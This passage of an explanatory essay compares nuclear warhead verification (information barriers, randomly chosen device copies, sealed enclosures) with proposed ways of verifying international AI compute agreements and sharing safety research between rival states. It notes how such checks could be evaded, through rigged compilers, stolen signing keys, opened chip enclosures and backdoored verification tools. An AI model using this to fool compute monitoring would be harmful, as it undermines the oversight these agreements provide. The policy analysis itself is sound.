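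The colored light still reveals a little. If inspectors could set a new threshold for every measurement, each answer could halve the possible range of the true ratio, and ten answers would narrow it about a thousandfold. The countries therefore have to fix the threshold in advance, but they don't have to keep it secret. People who probe a lab's misuse filter learn from its verdicts in a similar way.

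Norway and the United Kingdom wrote the software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly code, to find out which version would be easier to check. Ada is fairly easy to read, but a program called a compiler has to translate it into machine instructions. Assembly code is harder to read but much closer to those instructions. A rigged compiler could add a hidden switch that appears nowhere in the source code, so Tolk recommended buying compilers anonymously, along with as much of the hardware as possible.

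### Drawing a copy at random

Each side also wants to be the last to examine the device in private, because whoever goes last could tamper with it unchecked. The inspectors could add a transmitter, or the host could rig the result.

MacArthur and colleagues suggest making several copies. The host checks all of them, and the inspectors then choose one at random for the visit and one or more to take home. They can take apart the copies they bring home, since nobody will use those on a warhead. Both sides seal the remaining copies and keep them as spares.

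A hypothetical example shows how this discourages cheating. Suppose there are ten copies and the host secretly alters some of them. The inspectors always recognize an altered copy if they take it home. The host succeeds if the inspectors use an altered copy during the visit and take home only unaltered ones.

| Copies the host alters | Host succeeds, one copy taken home | Host caught, one copy taken home | Host succeeds, three copies taken home | Host caught, three copies taken home |
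|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 18% | 20% | 13% | 53% |
| 5 | 28% | 50% | 6% | 92% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

If the inspectors take home three copies, a host that cheats has at most a 13 percent chance of success, and to get that chance it must accept a 53 percent risk that the inspectors catch it. The host can know all this in advance. Only the inspectors' choice of copies has to stay secret until they make it, so it works like a key, as random checks on a lab's outgoing data do.

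The procedure has practical weaknesses. The chosen copy has to stay in the host's building, where the host might swap it, and the inspectors may not recognize every alteration. MacArthur and colleagues say that the operational details of random selection are still poorly understood, and that sealing and guarding many copies could become cumbersome and expensive.

### An open device in a closed building

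Even a trustworthy device can't make up for too much secrecy around it. In a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, British staff played the hosts and Norwegians the inspectors. For security reasons, the hosts withheld the building plans and wouldn't discuss how they had built the containers. The Norwegians couldn't identify routes for secretly removing material, or judge how well their seals and radiation detector would work. They also wondered whether the hosts could fool the detector.

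A green light shows only that a container holds the right kind of plutonium. The larger problem is how inspectors can know that a "warhead in a box" really is one, which the UK-Norway Initiative's report on its 2011 workshop calls the initialization problem. The report concludes that inspectors can never be completely certain while the host has to hide warhead designs.

Norway and the United Kingdom concluded from the British exercise that states should ask why each piece of information is classified. Warhead designs have to stay hidden from inspectors, but a host might show inspectors parts of a building's physical protection if they kept the information from the public and the host changed its security arrangements to compensate. The two countries wanted each disclosure to have a specific purpose, and did not recommend that states routinely share how they guard their stockpiles.

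An AI lab could treat foreign inspectors in much the same way. If they had to see where the guards stood, the lab could move the guards afterwards. But it can't replace the secrets in its training code, so it should look for a way to answer the inspectors' question without showing them the code.

### Open devices for AI chips

Rival governments might one day agree to limit how much computing power anyone uses to train a model. They would then want to check each other's data centers, but neither would want to show the other its weights or training methods.

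*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a proposal published in June 2025, would put something like an information barrier around every AI chip. A sealed enclosure would contain the chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could sign statements about the work and encrypt what leaves. Many such devices could combine their statements to support a claim about a large training run.

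Ideally, the guarantee processor would be standardized and open source. Its position also matters because, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an "Interlock" between the AI chip and the outside world would remove the need to trust the chip's internal workings. A country could therefore keep the design of its AI chips secret and disclose only the design of the part that monitors them.

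The enclosure is good enough for checking an agreement if nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed, even if someone could break into a few. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips, each in its own enclosure, and the operator has opened 1,000 of the enclosures. Inspectors who examine 300 at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one broken seal. If the operator had opened only ten, the chance would be about 3 percent, but ten chips are far too few to train a frontier model.

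A state that stole the signing key from a single guarantee processor could try to use it to sign false statements, as researchers have done with keys from today's sealed chips. The operator would also have these devices in its own building for years, while a warhead inspector's instrument is in use for days. Random inspections would therefore have to continue for as long as the agreement did.

Pakistan's worry about a kill switch would also apply here. The guarantee processor could optionally enforce rules on what the chip may do, so a country might fear that a rival could use it to shut down the country's data centers. Letting both sides read the code would help, but the designers want to update the devices as needs change, and a new version could contain a switch that the old one didn't. Both countries would have to inspect every update and approve it with their own keys. A device that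 only reports would probably be easier to accept.

### Checks that don't all depend on chips

Nobody should expect one device to carry a whole agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper by researchers affiliated with RAND, proposes six layers of verification. They include checks built into the chips, devices outside the chips, and methods that rely on people. Among the options are:

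- certificates that the hardware issues about the work it has done;
- taps that examine traffic on the data center's network;
- sensors that estimate computing from physical signals, such as the electricity a machine draws;
- programs that protect and encourage whistleblowers.

A power meter would still give accurate readings if a chip contained a hidden switch, and an engineer can report an undeclared training run without any device. Each kind of check can therefore catch some failures of the others. Most of these checks also stay useful if the other side knows how they work, though whistleblowers' identities need to be kept secret.

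Another option, similar to an information barrier but for software, is to repeat part of a training run. The operator would store the run's data and code and give inspectors digital fingerprints of them, so that it couldn't change them later without being detected. Inspectors would then choose parts of the run at random. A sealed computer that both sides trusted would repeat those parts and report only whether the results matched. Small differences in how chips round numbers can change the results slightly even when the operator is honest, so the method needs either exactly repeatable calculations or an agreed margin of error, in which a dishonest operator might hide something.

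### Which safety research rivals could share

Rivals might work together on more than inspection devices. Bucknall and colleagues considered four areas of AI safety research, using the United States and China as their main example. For each area, they asked whether cooperation could speed up AI progress everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm.

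| Area | Judgment | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of verifying claims about AI | Less difficult | They mostly confirm facts that the parties have already declared. Inspectors might learn about a data center's hardware or security systems, and a partner might plant a backdoor. |
| Shared protocols and good practice | Less difficult | They write down what all sides already know. States may push for standards that favor their own companies. |
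| Shared research infrastructure | More difficult | The same computers and software can help to build stronger or harmful systems, and a partner could tamper with them. |
| Tests of what models can do | More difficult | Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities can also improve it, and tests of hacking skill may involve secrets. |

Rivals could safely work together on tests for false or biased answers, but joint tests of hacking ability would be risky. Some verification methods might also reveal abilities that a model's own developers didn't know it had. To limit such surprises, the parties could agree in advance exactly what a method may measure. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries may photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

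One proposal for dealing with backdoors is to develop verification tools in the open and pay large rewards to outsiders who find flaws. Each government also has to convince a rival that it hasn't rigged the tool, and publication helps with that.

Standards for protecting model weights are one kind of protocol that rivals could share. Bucknall and colleagues say that each developer's specific measures "must remain confidential," but that rivals could still work together on general frameworks. They could study cryptography for protecting very large files, agree on how security hardware should connect to other systems, or develop ways for third parties to check a lab's security without seeing the weights. Countries have cooperated this way before on international cryptography standards, while keeping their own secure implementations.

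These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and no experiment tested them. Bucknall and colleagues also didn't set out to compare the benefits of cooperation in different areas, so a low-risk subject may not be the most useful one to share.

### When advice reveals a weakness

A government might still refuse to help a rival defend its labs, because the exchange can reveal gaps in its own defenses. If American engineers repeatedly asked their Chinese counterparts how they protected maintenance connections, the Chinese might guess that the Americans had a problem there. Bucknall and colleagues share this concern and want any cooperation on weight security limited to high-level protocols, so that it doesn't expose weaknesses in systems already in use.

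A general design reveals much less than a conversation about how an organization uses it. In 1981, about half of the US nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks, some 20 years after the invention of electronic locks. Soviet officials couldn't have learned that from the basic designs the United States had shared.

This objection is therefore much weaker when rivals share only general designs, especially in writing. It is stronger against long technical meetings, where each side can learn from the questions the other asks and the subjects it avoids.

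### Secure rivals are harder to watch

Better defenses at a rival's labs also make espionage harder. If American agencies follow Chinese AI progress partly by breaking into computers, they would lose information by teaching Chinese labs to keep intruders out. The nuclear locks posed less of this problem, since a locked warhead was no harder to photograph or count from outside.

Sharing only general designs doesn't remove this objection. A state can share the design of a defense that follows Kerckhoffs's principle without weakening its own security. But the rival then needs little else to protect itself, because the defense works for anyone who builds it correctly and chooses new keys.

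But some defenses would hinder the spies much less than others. A cap on outgoing data, for example, protects a model's weights but not a short report about what the model can do. The United States could help a rival use such a cap to keep its weights from criminals and still have some chance of learning how advanced the rival's models were. Compartmentalizing research would hide much more, so a government would have a better reason not to share its best methods for doing that.

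Inspections might replace some of the lost intelligence. Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish between trusting another state and being confident of noticing if it cheats. Two governments that barely trust each other could still have that confidence if their inspection methods were good enough. No such arrangement exists yet for AI, so a government that helped its rival now would lose intelligence before it had a replacement.

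Sharing a design may also do little to help a rival, since foreign labs can already read RAND's framework and the draft SL5 standard. Withholding a design hinders a rival only if the design contains something that public work lacks.

### What defensive research teaches attackers

Research on defense can also help attackers. Engineers have to try to break a sealed chip to find out whether it is secure, and the tools and skills they develop may work on a rival's chips. Tolk expected every party to an agreement to look for weaknesses in the shared equipment, which would leave each with people who had practiced on it. AI safety research has a related problem, because methods that make a model safer may also make it more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's judgments of its answers.

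A rival learns almost nothing about breaking in from knowing that two people must approve access to weights. It could learn a great deal from a program that finds flaws in firmware, or from a report on how testers got past a particular alarm. States can therefore share general designs and keep attack tools and detailed test results secret, at least until the owners have repaired the flaws.

Even with a general design, a rival may find a flaw that the inventors missed and keep quiet about it. If both countries use the design, the flaw exposes the rival too, but it could secretly repair its own systems and attack the other country's. The country sharing the design should therefore have its own specialists and outside testers attack it first, and be ready to replace it quickly if they missed something.
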